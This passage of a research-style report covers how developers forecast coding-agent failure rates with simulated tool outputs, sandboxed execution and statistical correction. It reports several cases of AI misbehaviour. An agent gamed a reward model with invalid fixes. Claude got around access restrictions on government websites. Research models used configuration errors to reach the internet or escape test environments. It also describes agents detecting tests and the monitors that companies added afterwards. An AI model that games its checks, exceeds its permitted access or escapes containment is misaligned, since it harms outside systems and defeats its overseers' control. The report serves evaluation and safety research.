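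## Language models that predict what code execution would return

OpenAI's simulator for Codex could run many commands in a container, but other researchers have tried to do without a container by having language models predict the results. They mainly wanted to train agents cheaply, though some also compared the predictions with real execution. In the comparison closest to a coding agent's work, the measured failure rate was about 1.3 times as high with simulated command outputs as with real ones.

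### One bug fix in SWE-World

*SWE-World* (Sun, Song et al., 2026) divides an agent's commands into two groups. Listing, searching, reading and editing files requires only a copy of the project, so a light sandbox runs these commands. Running the project's code also requires its dependencies, so a language model called the transition model predicts the result instead. A separate reward model predicts whether the finished work passes the tests.

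The `page_count` fix would go through the system like this:

1. The agent opens the file, and the sandbox returns its actual text.
2. The agent edits the division, and the sandbox changes the file.
3. The agent runs the tests with `pytest`. The transition model receives the bug report, a short analysis of the bug, the command, the relevant code, the agent's edits so far and the reference fix. It writes what the command would print, along with a return code.
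4. The agent submits its work. The reward model receives similar information and the tests themselves. It writes a test report, then gives a verdict of 1 if it expects every test to pass and 0 otherwise.

If the agent had added one instead of rounding up, the transition model would have to work out that the code would return three pages for 40 products. The reference fix, which the agent never sees, makes this prediction easier. Ordinary user sessions usually have no reference fix, so a simulator would probably predict less accurately when replaying them.

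The sandbox contains real files, so the agent's edits persist during the simulation. But the transition model returns only text and a return code. If the agent runs a script that should create a file, the model may predict success even though the file won't exist when the agent looks for it.

### Predictions compared with real containers

Sun and colleagues trained the two models on records of agents working in real containers. They don't report how often a predicted command output matched the real one. In one published example, the prediction for a script that reproduces a bug in the web framework Django matches the real output almost line by line, but a single chosen example is weak evidence of typical accuracy.

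The better evidence is indirect. The researchers had the same agent, MiniMax-M2.1, attempt SWE-bench Verified with command outputs from different sources, and always ran the real tests on its final code:

| Source of command outputs | Failure rate | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Real containers | 31.6% | – |
| Transition model, 72 billion parameters | 39.8% | 1.3× too high |
| GLM-4.7, without special training | 40.6% | 1.3× too high |
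| MiniMax-M2.1, without special training | 43.8% | 1.4× too high |
| Transition model, 32 billion parameters | 44.8% | 1.4× too high |

All four simulators made the agent look worse than it was. The training records came from GLM-4.6 and MiniMax-M2. MiniMax-M2 is closely related to the tested agent, so the error could be larger for a candidate that works differently. The results don't show which wrong outputs caused the extra failures.

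Sun and colleagues also compared predicted verdicts with real test results on runs held out of training, about 45% of which had actually failed. The error rates and forecasts in this table follow from their published accuracy, precision and recall.

| Source of verdicts | Correct verdicts | Broken fixes accepted | Working fixes rejected | Forecast failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 74.0% | 44% | 11% | 31% |
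| GLM-4.7 | 76.8% | 31% | 16% | 40% |
| Reward model, 32 billion parameters | 75.4% | 27% | 23% | 46% |
| Reward model, 72 billion parameters | 77.0% | 27% | 19% | 43% |

The models without special training were too lenient. The larger reward model's forecast of 43% is close to the true figure, but only because its two kinds of error nearly cancel out, as they did in Gonuguntla's stitched logs.

These errors would not cancel for a better agent, because it would submit fewer broken fixes that the model could wrongly accept and more working fixes that it could wrongly reject. If the larger reward model's error rates stayed the same, its predicted failure rate would be about 25% for an agent that really fails 10% of tasks. If a new release halved the agent's real failure rate from 20% to 10%, the predicted rate would fall only from 30% to 25%.

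### Single steps checked by a program

*EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) measures the accuracy of individual simulated steps. It uses 400 tool calls from 167 small software environments, such as a system for managing investment funds. For each call, the simulating model receives the complete stored data, the call and the tool's source code. It predicts the tool's message and lists the changes to the data. A program applies those changes and compares the result with the data the real tool produced. The prediction is correct only if every field matches.

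The table gives the range across seven models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, all without extended reasoning:

| Kind of step | Steps | Correct data | Correct message |
|---|---|---|---|
| The call fails | 20 | 100% | 15–95% |
| The call succeeds but changes nothing | 80 | 99–100% | 65–84% |
| 1 or 2 changes | 50 | 22–50% | 10–96% |
| 3 to 6 changes | 200 | 8.5–17.5% | 12.5–81.5% |
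| 7 to 12 changes | 50 | 4–28% | 8–74% |

The lowest message scores are partly due to formatting, because two models often returned the right text without the structure around it. The data scores are more worrying. In a larger set with 100 calls for each number of changes, accuracy was 53% to 81% on calls that made one change and 1% to 6% on calls that made five. It recovered somewhat at seven, and Liu and colleagues found in the original set that the successes with many changes were mostly repetitive, such as blocking ten consecutive dates in a calendar. Reasoning before answering made little difference. The models got 19% to 25% of the data-changing steps right with it and 10% to 23% without it.

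The scoring is strict. For a call that checks a login code and should update five fields, Qwen3.5 listed all five but got the time of the check wrong by 34 seconds, so its prediction counted as wrong. No simulator could have predicted the exact time, and the difference would rarely matter to an agent. But such unpredictable values occur in only about a quarter of the failures with three or more changes. A more serious error was leaving out new records, such as log entries. When a call should have added a record, the failed predictions omitted it 68% to 79% of the time.

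The agent often can't notice these mistakes when they happen. With five changes, four of the models still predicted exactly the right message in 73% to 90% of the cases where they got the data wrong. The agent would read that its command had worked and discover the problem only if it later looked at the data.

EnvSimBench gives the simulator the correct data before every step, so it doesn't test whether the simulator can keep track of changes over several steps. That should be harder, because errors can build up. If its errors were independent and it never repaired them, even the model that was right on 81% of single changes would have completely correct data after five such steps only 35% of the time.

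These are business tools, which differ from a coding agent's commands. A test run mainly produces text, and SWE-World's sandbox handles edits. The coding commands most like these tools are those that change many things at once, such as installing a package or updating a database's structure.

### Simulators written as code

An ordinary program can keep track of data without relying on a language model's memory. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *MCP-Persona*, had a language model write such programs for personal and office applications. They first sent both valid and invalid requests to the real services and recorded the responses. The model then used these records to write Python code that checks each request against a file of stored data, updates the file and returns a response.

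The researchers tested this on 50 recorded calls to Lark, an office application, half of which had succeeded. They restored the data to its original condition before each call and compared the results with a simulator based only on Lark's documentation:

| Simulator | Agreed with Lark on success or failure | Invalid calls accepted | Valid calls rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code based on recorded responses | 47 of 50 | 1 of 25 | 2 of 25 |
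| Based on documentation only | 29 of 50 | 8 of 25 | 13 of 25 |

This large improvement shows the value of recorded responses more than the value of code, because the two simulators also had different information. The test covers one application, and the 94% agreement would overstate the simulator's accuracy if any of the 50 calls were among the records used to write its code. The test also restores the data before each call, so it doesn't measure errors that build up over a run, and neither does EnvSimBench.

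For a coding agent, this approach suits outside services. An issue tracker simulated in code could record that the candidate had closed a ticket, which isn't possible with read-only access to the real tracker. The approach is much less useful for the project's own code. A program that reproduced the test results for every possible edit would have to do the same work as the project and its tests, so a developer might as well run those.

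### Which way each error shifts a failure rate

Simulator errors can make a candidate look better or worse. The table gives the likely direction for task failures, if real tests decide the outcome, and for misbehaviour:

| Simulator error | Measured task failures | Measured misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Lets a broken command succeed | Too high, because the agent misses a warning | Too low, because the agent meets fewer obstacles |
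| Invents an error | Too high | Too high, if the false obstacle provokes a workaround |
| Forgets an earlier edit | Too high | Unclear |
| Gives too much help | Too low | Too low |

The misbehaviour column is conjecture, since none of these studies compared rates of misbehaviour in simulated and real runs. For task failures, SWE-World measured the combined effect of all the errors in its command outputs, and found that they inflated the failure rate by a factor of 1.3 to 1.4. The contribution of each kind of error is unknown, but there is some evidence of how often each occurs.

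**Letting a broken command succeed.** *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents* (Chen and Chen, 2026) tested how well three open models predict the results of their own possible actions in ALFWorld, a text-based household simulation. Llama-3.1-8B predicted success for 86% of the actions that would fail, and the two larger models did so for 25% and 27%. If the simulator also gives the final verdict, wrongly predicting success lowers the count of task failures instead of raising it, as with the 27% of broken fixes that SWE-World's reward models accepted.

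**Inventing an error.** In one EnvSimBench call, the agent added three valid wildlife sightings. Three models predicted that the tool would reject them for an "invalid latitude", and a fourth predicted that it would reject them as duplicates, although they were more than eleven days apart. The tool's code had no rule that would have rejected them. Reducing undeserved successes can make invented errors more common. When Chen and Chen had the models check whether an action was possible before predicting its result, Llama's undeserved successes fell from 86% to 32%, but it rejected a quarter of the valid actions. The larger models' undeserved successes fell to 11% and 3%.

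**Forgetting an earlier edit.** No rate is available for this error over a whole run. In EnvSimBench, one model made a related mistake even within a single step, refusing to complete a task because it was "already completed" although its prompt listed the task as in progress. The effect on agents is better documented. In experiments by Pakhomov and colleagues, agents completed fewer tasks when the reported result of a database write was false. It is unclear whether this error would make agents misbehave more or less, because a vanished edit might push an agent into a workaround or reveal that the tools are fake.

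A transition model that has the reference fix in its prompt could give the agent too much help, for example by writing an error message that points to the right line when the real message would be vague. Agents in *LH-Bench* recovered more often after clear messages, so this could make them recover more often in simulation than in real execution. How often simulators do this is unknown. If it happened in SWE-World, the other errors outweighed its effect.

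### Training an agent and forecasting its failures

Simulators with these flaws can still be good enough for training. Sun and colleagues trained one model on 5,700 runs with simulated command outputs and another on 5,700 runs from real containers. In real tests on SWE-bench Verified, the first model solved 52.2% of tasks and the second solved 51.4%.

Training can tolerate simulation errors that would make a forecast inaccurate, because the developer chooses which runs to train on. Sun and colleagues kept only the simulated runs that their reward model judged successful. A run ruined by a false error message would usually have been discarded, whereas a developer making a forecast would have to count it as a failure. The agent could still learn useful habits from the remaining runs.

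Invented details matter less in training too. In *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (Li, Inan and colleagues, 2025), GPT-5 and o4-mini wrote entire practice runs, including the tool outputs. In one example, the simulator makes up an airline customer's address and date of birth. An agent can learn to look up a customer before changing a booking even if the customer's details are fictional. Qwen3-8B's average score on a benchmark of airline and retail tasks rose from 24% to 49% after the model was trained on such runs. Part of that gain may come from imitating the stronger models that wrote them.

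A less realistic simulation is sometimes preferable for training. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) presents models that simulate terminals, software projects and five other environments. Its developers can instruct the simulator to return incomplete results or make an installation run out of disk space, so that an agent practises handling rare problems. They report larger gains from adding this kind of training than from training in real environments alone. Making rare problems common would distort a forecast of the agent's failure rate unless the developer corrected for how often those problems really occur.

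Sun and colleagues trained an agent using rewards from a version of the reward model that did not reason before giving its verdict. The agent learned to submit short, invalid fixes that the model accepted, and its runs became much shorter after about 20 training steps.

Using a reward model to choose the best of eight attempts at each task raised the share of tasks solved from 55.0% to 68.2% in real tests. But the reward model's prompt includes the reference fix and the tests, so this result doesn't show how well it could choose between attempts at a new problem.

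In these training experiments, a real test afterwards shows whether the simulator was good enough, but a developer who forecasts failures with simulation instead of real execution has no such check before release.

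## What sandboxed real execution costs

A developer can get that check by actually running the candidate's commands on at least some tasks. Most of the money goes on the candidate's tokens, which a simulated test also uses. Containers and computing time are cheap by comparison. Building the environments can take from hours to years of labour, depending on whose projects the test uses. Real execution also has its own errors, and a safe sandbox leaves out much of what the agent will meet in practice.

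### Model fees for one run

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, report 21,730 runs by nine models on nine benchmarks of coding, web browsing, science and customer service. The runs cost about $40,000 in total, or $1.84 each. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) reports a similar total, about $46,000, for a slightly larger set of results from the same leaderboard, and describes its cost figures as API fees. The $1.84 therefore seems to cover model tokens but not the virtual machines.

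Costs vary widely around the average, depending on the model and the benchmark. In September 2025, Kapoor and colleagues recorded prices of $15 per million input tokens for Claude Opus 4.1 and $0.10 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. According to *EarlyEval* (2026), one attempt at every task in SWE-bench Verified costs several hundred dollars with a frontier model, so roughly a dollar per task. On SWE-bench Multimodal, where runs are longer, the most expensive of three models cost more than $2,200.

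Even the cost of a finished run can be hard to establish. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) found a set of 50 SWE-bench runs with a published cost of $489.29 and reconstructed the actual cost as $41.76. The published cost was $9.79 per run, 11.7 times the reconstructed $0.84. The difference came from prompt caching, a discount providers give on text their model has recently processed.

Caching matters so much because the harness resends the whole history to the model at every step. If each of 50 steps adds 2,000 tokens, the history reaches only 100,000 tokens, but the prompts total 2.55 million. At $3 per million tokens, the input would cost $7.65 without caching, or $1.04 if repeated text is billed at a tenth of the normal price. A developer budgeting for a test from published costs needs to know whether those costs assume caching. Developers testing their own models pay for computing instead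 of list prices, so their bills may be lower still.

Some methods save tokens by running less. *EarlyEval* predicts a run's outcome before it ends, so the evaluator can stop it early. On SWE-bench Verified and two other benchmarks, this substantially reduced steps and tokens while preserving each agent's success rate and the agents' ranking. Stopping early is less suitable for measuring misbehaviour, because Zhao and colleagues found that agents often fabricate evidence only after their decisive error.

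### Machines, storage and set-up

Machine time costs little because an agent's container doesn't need to be large and is idle for much of the run, while the model generates its next command. In an AppWorld study described below, *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (Liu and Lu, 2026) gave each container two processors and 4 GB of memory. At an assumed five cents per processor-hour, two processors would cost ten cents an hour.

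Waiting is a bigger problem than the price. If each of 10,000 runs takes an hour, one machine needs more than a year to finish them, while 200 machines need about two days. Kapoor and colleagues cut their evaluations from weeks to hours by spreading them over hundreds of virtual machines. No software existed to start, configure and shut down those machines, so they wrote it themselves, and they describe this as a significant engineering project.

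Storage depends on the number of different environments. A container starts from an image, which is a stored copy of the operating system, the project and its dependencies. At an assumed 2 GB per image, the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified need 1,000 GB, however many times a developer runs them. A test built from 10,000 different user sessions could need 20,000 GB. Images with the same operating system or libraries can share those files, so the actual figures could be much lower.

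Labour also grows with the number of environments. An old project may work only with an old version of its programming language and with packages that have since changed or disappeared. Somebody has to find a combination that installs and passes the project's tests before an agent can start. Benchmark designers do this once for everyone, but setting up their benchmarks still takes effort. A single benchmark could take a person a week to set up before Kapoor and colleagues built their common harness, which cut that to hours.

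The environments also need maintenance. Terminal-Bench (2026), a benchmark of command-line tasks, changed 28 tasks in its May update. Success rates rose most on tasks where agents had failed because software had changed since the task was written, the container was too small, or the instructions were wrong. Harnesses can also break when a model provider changes its interface. Several harnesses that Kapoor and colleagues were using stopped working when OpenAI removed one setting from its interface for o3 and o4-mini.

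### A bill for 10,000 runs

The table compares three ways to do 10,000 runs on an existing 500-task benchmark. The candidate's tokens cost $1.84 per run, as on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, and set-up takes one person-week, the figure Kapoor and colleagues mention. The other unit costs are assumptions: labour costs $100 per hour; each run uses two processors for an hour, at five cents per processor; each image takes up 2 GB, stored for one month at ten cents per GB; and the simulator uses as many tokens as the candidate, at the same price.

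| Cost | Sandboxed execution | Tool simulator alone | Tool simulator with a container |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate's tokens | $18,400 | $18,400 | $18,400 |
| Simulator's tokens | – | $18,400 | $18,400 |
| Machine time | $1,000 | – | $1,000 |
| Image storage | $100 | – | $100 |
| Set-up | $4,000 | – | $4,000 |
| **Total** | **$23,500** | **$36,800** | **$41,900** |

Replacing the containers with a simulator saves $5,100, or 22% of the cost of real execution, before the simulator's own cost. The simulator therefore breaks even at 51 cents per run, about 28% of what the candidate costs. A simulator that reads the full history before each answer, as the candidate does, will cost more than that unless it runs on a much cheaper model. A cheaper model may predict outputs less accurately, as the smaller of SWE-World's two trained simulators did.

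The design in the third column resembles the one OpenAI uses for Codex traffic. Such a test requires everything listed in the table, but unlike plain execution, it can imitate services that the sandbox doesn't contain.

These totals depend most on the price of the candidate's tokens. At the reconstructed $0.84 per run from *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks*, the tokens would cost about $8,400, and at the published $9.79, about $98,000. The other costs would stay the same. Using a language model to check every run for misbehaviour adds tokens to all three columns.

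The comparison changes if the developer wants to forecast behaviour in ordinary use, because the runs then come from many different projects. If restoring each of 10,000 sessions took an engineer half an hour, the labour would cost $500,000 at $100 an hour, and a simulator would look cheap. SWE-World avoids installing dependencies, and *Trace2Eval* has agents do the restoring, so the developer pays for tokens instead of labour.

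Rare failures are expensive to observe even on a prepared benchmark. If the candidate fails 30% of its tasks, 10,000 executed runs produce 3,000 failures for the $23,500, or about $8 each. OpenAI's monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 0.063% of GPT-6 Astra's simulated Codex tasks. At that rate, the same 10,000 runs would contain about six cases, at more than $3,700 each.

### How memory limits change the score

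For this money, the developer gets outputs from real programs, but the agent's success still depends on the machine it runs on. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports that when the company ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 on its own cluster, the scores didn't match the official leaderboard. As many as 6% of tasks failed because of container errors, most of them unrelated to the model's ability.

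The cause was a pair of settings, the amount of memory reserved for each container and the amount at which the system kills the container. Anthropic had set both to the benchmark's recommended figure, so a momentary spike above it was enough to end a run. The leaderboard's provider let containers exceed the figure temporarily.

Anthropic then tested the same Claude model, with the same harness and tasks, under six levels of restriction. The results for three of them were:

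| Resources | Runs lost to infrastructure errors | Change in success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly the recommended amount | 5.8% | – |
| Up to three times that amount | 2.1% | Within noise (p = 0.40) |
| No limit | 0.5% | +6 percentage points (p < 0.01) |

Tripling the limit prevented almost two thirds of the errors but barely changed the success rate, because most of the runs that had crashed were going to fail anyway. When the limit was raised further, success rose faster than errors fell, because the agents could use methods that need a lot of memory, such as installing large packages or running heavy test suites.

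One task is to build a Bayesian network. Some models start by installing the usual Python data science packages, and under a strict limit the container runs out of memory before they write any code. Others program the mathematics themselves and need very little memory. A memory limit can therefore change which of two models looks better.

SWE-bench tasks are less demanding. On 227 of them, with ten runs each, increasing memory fivefold raised the success rate by only 1.54 percentage points.

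Extra failures caused by limits distort a forecast more when the agent is better. If an agent fails 40% of tasks without limits, six extra percentage points make the measured rate 1.15 times as high. If it fails 10%, they make the rate 1.6 times as high, a larger error than SWE-World's simulated outputs caused. A developer forecasting failures for customers would need to match the limits of the customers' machines, because an agent tested with unlimited memory may fail more often on an ordinary laptop.

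Discarding crashed runs can still bias the failure rate. Suppose 40 of 100 runs would fail even without crashing, and six of those 40 crash. Leaving out the six gives 34 failures in 94 runs, or 36% instead of 40%. Anthropic recommends separately setting the amount of resources reserved for a run and the limit at which the run is killed. The gap should be large enough to absorb spikes but small enough that scores at the two levels agree within noise. Terminal-Bench used this method to reset its limits for version 4.0, which has fewer timeouts and errors than version 3.0.

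Nobody seems to have measured whether tight limits also affect misbehaviour. They plausibly do, since Williams and colleagues found that unexpected tool failures often cause it, and a command that stops for no visible reason is one such failure.

### Chance, missing tasks and broken tasks

Two executed tests with identical settings can give different results. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified from three models in two harnesses. An agent's success rate varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which single attempt per task they counted. The standard deviation was above 1.5 points even at temperature 0. Averaging four attempts per task would halve that standard deviation but cost four times as much.

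Anthropic also noticed that success rates varied with the time of day, probably because heavy traffic slows the model's responses and some runs then time out. The company has not measured this effect, and advises running a test at several times and on several days.

Some tasks never run. The research group Epoch AI notes that OpenAI tested o3 and o4-mini on only 477 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified because of infrastructure problems. If a model fails 30% of the 477, its failure rate on all 500 could be anywhere from 28.6% to 33.2%. The missing tasks may well be unusual, because a project that is hard for the evaluator to run is probably hard for the agent too.

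Other tasks run but give the wrong verdict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, another benchmark of software work, are broken. Tests that reject correct solutions make the failure rate too high, and tests that accept wrong ones make it too low. Containers don't fix either error, because they run whatever tests the benchmark supplies.

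The harness can also be faulty. Kapoor and colleagues had to exclude one of their agents because answers had leaked into its prompt. They found the leak by having a language model read the logs, after they had already spent a significant amount on the runs.

### Rebuilding a recorded run exactly

Forked runs and restored user sessions require an executed environment to reproduce a past environment. Liu and Lu tested how closely it can do so in AppWorld, the simulation of everyday apps. They took all 71 failed runs from an archive of 147 runs by a 2024 version of GPT-4o and reran the recorded code in fresh containers, without calling a model. A run counted as reproduced if its printed outputs, database changes and final test results all matched the archive twice in a row.

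Rerunning with the declared settings, including the random seed, reproduced 42 of the 71 runs. Resetting the random-number generator before every step raised the number to 68. Of the other three, two differed only in the wording of an error message, and one exceeded its time limit.

Long runs did worst under the declared settings. Only 4 of the 24 runs with at least 20 steps matched, compared with 21 when Liu and Lu reset the random number generator each time. Logins were the main problem, because AppWorld chooses a login token's expiry time at random and the printed token then differs from the recorded one. Runs with at most one login always matched, but only 1 of the 30 runs with two or more logins did.

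Most of these mismatches did not change the final results. In 25 of the 29 runs that failed the check, the first difference was in the text of a token. Liu and Lu executed the rest of the recorded code anyway, and 24 of the 25 runs ended with the right database contents and test results, while the other ran out of time. However, a live agent might have reacted to the changed text, and replaying recorded code can't show whether it would have.

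The remaining four runs had the opposite problem. All the printed outputs and test results matched, but the databases contained different rows. An evaluator who checked only what the agent saw would have accepted all four.

Matching databases also don't guarantee that two rebuilt copies will behave the same way. For one long run, both rebuilding methods passed every check but left the random-number generators at different positions. When Liu and Lu sent both copies the same request for a password-reset code, the copies returned the same response but stored different data. Giving both generators the same starting value before the request removed the difference.

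A second experiment on this run had more serious consequences. One copy had issued a new token at each login, while the other had issued the same token each time. Liu and Lu logged out of both copies and then used each copy's first token to add a song to a playlist. The first copy added the song. The second rejected the token, because logging out had cancelled the only one it had. An agent taking over at that point could have continued in the first copy but would have received an error in the second.

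Resetting the generator before every step reproduces more of the record but does not necessarily restore the original state. The check itself can also introduce errors. If Liu and Lu had compared the databases after the benchmark's grader ran, the count would have fallen from 68 to 58, because the export software was by then reading from the wrong copy.

A coding agent's environment contains the same kinds of hidden state, such as session tokens, temporary file names and the order in which parallel tests finish. Comparing return codes, as Gonuguntla did in forked runs, would reveal few differences in this state. But mismatches probably don't occur at the same rate in coding environments as in AppWorld. All the AppWorld runs came from one model and one old version of the software, and Liu and Lu found no mismatches when they repeated the exercise on 12 runs from a tool-call benchmark, where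 most calls were file operations. Their method is also cheap enough for routine use. At five cents per processor-hour and their normal limit of two minutes per attempt, all 284 attempts in the main study would cost about a dollar.

### What a sandbox leaves out

A perfect copy of a user's project would still lack everything outside the project. In the `page_count` example, a container can run the function and its tests. At a real company, the agent might also look up the bug in an issue tracker, test the change on a build server and send it to a colleague for review. The tracker and build server are private services that require credentials. The colleague might object to the change or be editing the same file.

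When a sandbox lacks a service, the measured task failure rate tends to rise because the agent can't finish work that depends on that service. Evaluators often avoid this by choosing only self-contained tasks, which may be easier or harder than what users ask for.

In tests for misbehaviour, leaving things out of the sandbox mostly makes the candidate look safer. An agent can't delete a colleague's virtual machines or use a password it was never meant to find if the sandbox contains neither. Developers have good reasons not to put real passwords in a test environment. They can plant false ones, but the agent may then detect that it is in a test, since a classifier identified practically every SWE-bench run that OpenAI gave it as a test. In other cases, something missing from the sandbox could provoke misbehaviour, for example if the agent works around an unreachable package server.

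Simulators written as code can fill some of these gaps, and a local copy of a package server can provide the files that most projects install. Colleagues are harder to replace because they respond to what the agent did, and any simulated colleague reintroduces the errors of a language model.

### Opening the network

Connecting the sandbox to the internet gives the agent current documentation, real packages and real websites. It also gives the agent access to the answers of public benchmarks. Cursor, which makes a coding tool and its own model, Composer, examined runs on SWE-bench Pro and found that in 63% of its successes, Claude Opus 4.8 Max had retrieved the existing fix instead of working it out. The company then sealed the projects' version histories and restricted internet access:

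| Model | Failure rate, open environment | Failure rate, restricted environment | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 Max | 12.9% | 27.0% | 2.1× |
| Composer 2.5 | 25.3% | 46.0% | 1.8× |

If the restricted results are right, real execution in an open environment made the models look about twice as reliable as they were. The restrictions may also have removed documentation that an honest programmer would use, which could explain some of the difference. But a user's new bug has no published fix, so a test that gives the model access to one is less realistic.

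If 30% of the tasks are broken, as OpenAI estimates, a success rate of 87.1% means that Opus passed more than half of the broken ones. The leaked fixes may also explain this, because Opus could have copied the reference fix, which passes even a test that unfairly rejects every other solution.

Access to other people's systems is the more serious difficulty. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude acted in ways its developers had not intended on real websites, some of them run by US federal, state and local agencies. Claude exploited a basic software flaw, got around access restrictions and submitted a sensitive form. Anthropic notified the agencies and briefed the White House. The company says the real-world impact was minimal, and considers this behaviour much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents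 it had reported in July and September. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic has cut live web access for its internal evaluations.

Some such access is unintended. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that in one of the earlier incidents, an outside organisation's misconfigured test environment let the model reach the internet. Afterwards, Anthropic searched transcripts of its recent internal evaluations for similar cases. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that no model had broken out of the company's own sandbox software to reach outside resources. Models had used various configuration mistakes, but had not compromised any outside system in doing so. Anthropic now runs a classifier that blocks suspected escape attempts before the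 command executes, ends the task and alerts a person.

OpenAI stopped work altogether for a time. It paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after its monitors caught a research model using a configuration error to gain limited internet access. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* describes the limits that followed:

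- OpenAI trains its models without live internet access, in isolated environments behind network barriers, and has teams of its own models try to get through those barriers.
- Monitors follow everything that the most capable research models do. If one reaches the internet, the system pauses the work and alerts security staff.
- A central control system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. It also stops the output if the control system itself becomes unavailable.
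- A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before employees can use it, and another before its release to the public.

OpenAI says the July incident involving Hugging Face showed that isolation alone can't contain highly capable models, and it doesn't claim that its own isolated environments are impossible to breach.

The cost of real execution should include these measures, although no published figure separates their cost from that of the companies' other security work. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security starting in April. At $100 an hour each, 150 engineers cost $600,000 a week, about 25 times the total cost of 10,000 sandboxed runs. There may also be legal costs. EconoTimes reports that California has sued OpenAI over at least 80 incidents in which agents escaped their test environments.

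The restrictions limit what a developer can learn before release. Under OpenAI's new rules, a model first works with live internet access and company systems when employees begin to use it, and by then its mistakes can affect real services. Before that, a developer can run the model's commands only in environments that contain no real target for the behaviour Anthropic reported in October. A developer who counts zero cases in such a test learns nothing about how often the model would act this way on the open internet, and can't tell whether a simulator's forecast of that rate is too high or too low.

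## Correcting simulated failure rates with a few executed runs

A developer who has simulated thousands of runs can execute a small random sample of the same tasks, measure how far off the simulated failure rate is, and correct it. This works for failures that occur in a few percent of runs, if simulated and executed runs tend to fail on the same tasks. It helps little with rare misbehaviour, which requires other ways of sampling.

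### The paired design

The developer picks n tasks at random and runs the candidate on each of them twice, once with the tool simulator and once in a sandbox. For each pair, Y is 1 if the executed run fails and 0 if it doesn't, and f is the same for the simulated run. The developer also has N further simulated runs. The corrected failure rate is

simulated failure rate in the N runs + average of (Y − f) in the n pairs.

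If the simulator makes failures too rare, the first term is too low, but the second is too high by the same amount on average. The variance of the estimate is

Var(Y − f)/n + Var(f)/N,

and its square root is the standard error.

Statisticians have long used easily collected measurements in this way, a technique called control variates. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) uses the idea to combine a few real measurements with many predictions from a machine-learning system. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) applies it to robots in a method called SureSim.

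Suppose a developer runs 500 pairs with these results, and 2.2% of 50,000 further simulated runs fail:

| | Simulated run failed | Simulated run succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| **Executed run failed** | 8 | 12 |
| **Executed run succeeded** | 2 | 478 |

In the 500 pairs, 20 executed runs and 10 simulated runs failed, so the average difference is 2 percentage points and the corrected rate is 4.2%. The difference is +1 in 12 pairs, −1 in 2 and 0 in the rest, which gives a standard error of about 0.75 points. The 500 executed runs alone would give a rate of 4.0% with a standard error of 0.88 points, and the developer would need about 690 executed runs to reduce that error to 0.75 points.

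The simulation alone underestimated the failure rate by a factor of about 1.9. Its standard error was only 0.07 points because it included 50,000 runs, so without the pairs the developer would have had a precise but wrong estimate.

Removing that bias is worth more than saving 190 executed runs. At the unit costs assumed earlier, 50,000 runs with a tool simulator would cost about $184,000, while 190 sandboxed runs on a prepared benchmark would cost a few hundred dollars. The correction therefore makes sense for a developer who is simulating anyway, perhaps to search for new kinds of misbehaviour, or who has a much cheaper substitute for execution.

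The pairs must be a random sample of the tasks the corrected rate is meant to cover. If the developer can rebuild only some user sessions in a sandbox, the correction holds only for sessions of that kind. The correction also moves the estimate towards the failure rate in the sandbox, which can differ from the rate in real use.

### When the simulation adds noise

In the example, eight of the ten simulated failures also occurred in real execution. If the two sets of failures were unrelated, the variances of Y and f would add, and the standard error would be about 1.1 points, larger than if we ignored the simulation. For failures this uncommon, the correction reduces the standard error only if more than about half of the simulated failures also occur in real execution.

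Badithela and colleagues ran into this problem with a robot arm that puts objects in a box. From three easy starting positions, the arm scored 0.98 out of 1 on average, and the simulator could not predict the few cases in which it did worse. The correlation between simulated and real scores was −0.05. The real scores had a variance of 0.014, but the differences between paired real and simulated scores had a variance of 0.029, so adding simulation did not improve the estimate. The same problem arises with a good coding agent because it has few failures to predict.

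A weight on the simulation avoids the loss. The estimate becomes

λ × simulated failure rate + average of (Y − λf).

With λ = 1 this is the plain correction, and with λ = 0 it is the executed rate alone. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, even when the predictions are biased. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, estimate the best λ from the data, which makes the method essentially never worse than using the real measurements alone. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, give the best weight and the resulting variance as

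λ = N/(N + n) × Cov(Y, f)/Var(f),

variance = (1/n) × (1 − N/(N + n) × ρ²) × Var(Y),

where ρ is the correlation between Y and f. In the example, ρ is 0.55, the best weight is 0.77 and the standard error falls slightly, to 0.73 points. If the failures were unrelated, λ would be close to zero and the standard error would return to 0.88.

With only 10 or 20 failures, the estimated weight is uncertain. Badithela and colleagues also warn that in small samples, the usual confidence intervals for control variates can contain the true value less often than they should. SureSim's intervals are valid at any sample size but wider.

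### How much correlation is enough

When simulated runs are plentiful, the best weight cuts the variance by roughly ρ². A correlation of 0.55 saves about 30% of the executed runs, while one of 0.3 saves only 9%. The robotics results show the same dependence:

| Test | Correlation | Expensive trials saved |
|---|---|---|
| Robot arm trained on one task (SureSim) | 0.70 | Over 25% |
| Robot arm with a general-purpose model, four starting positions (SureSim) | 0.59 | Over 20% |
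| The same, three easy starting positions (SureSim) | −0.05 | None |
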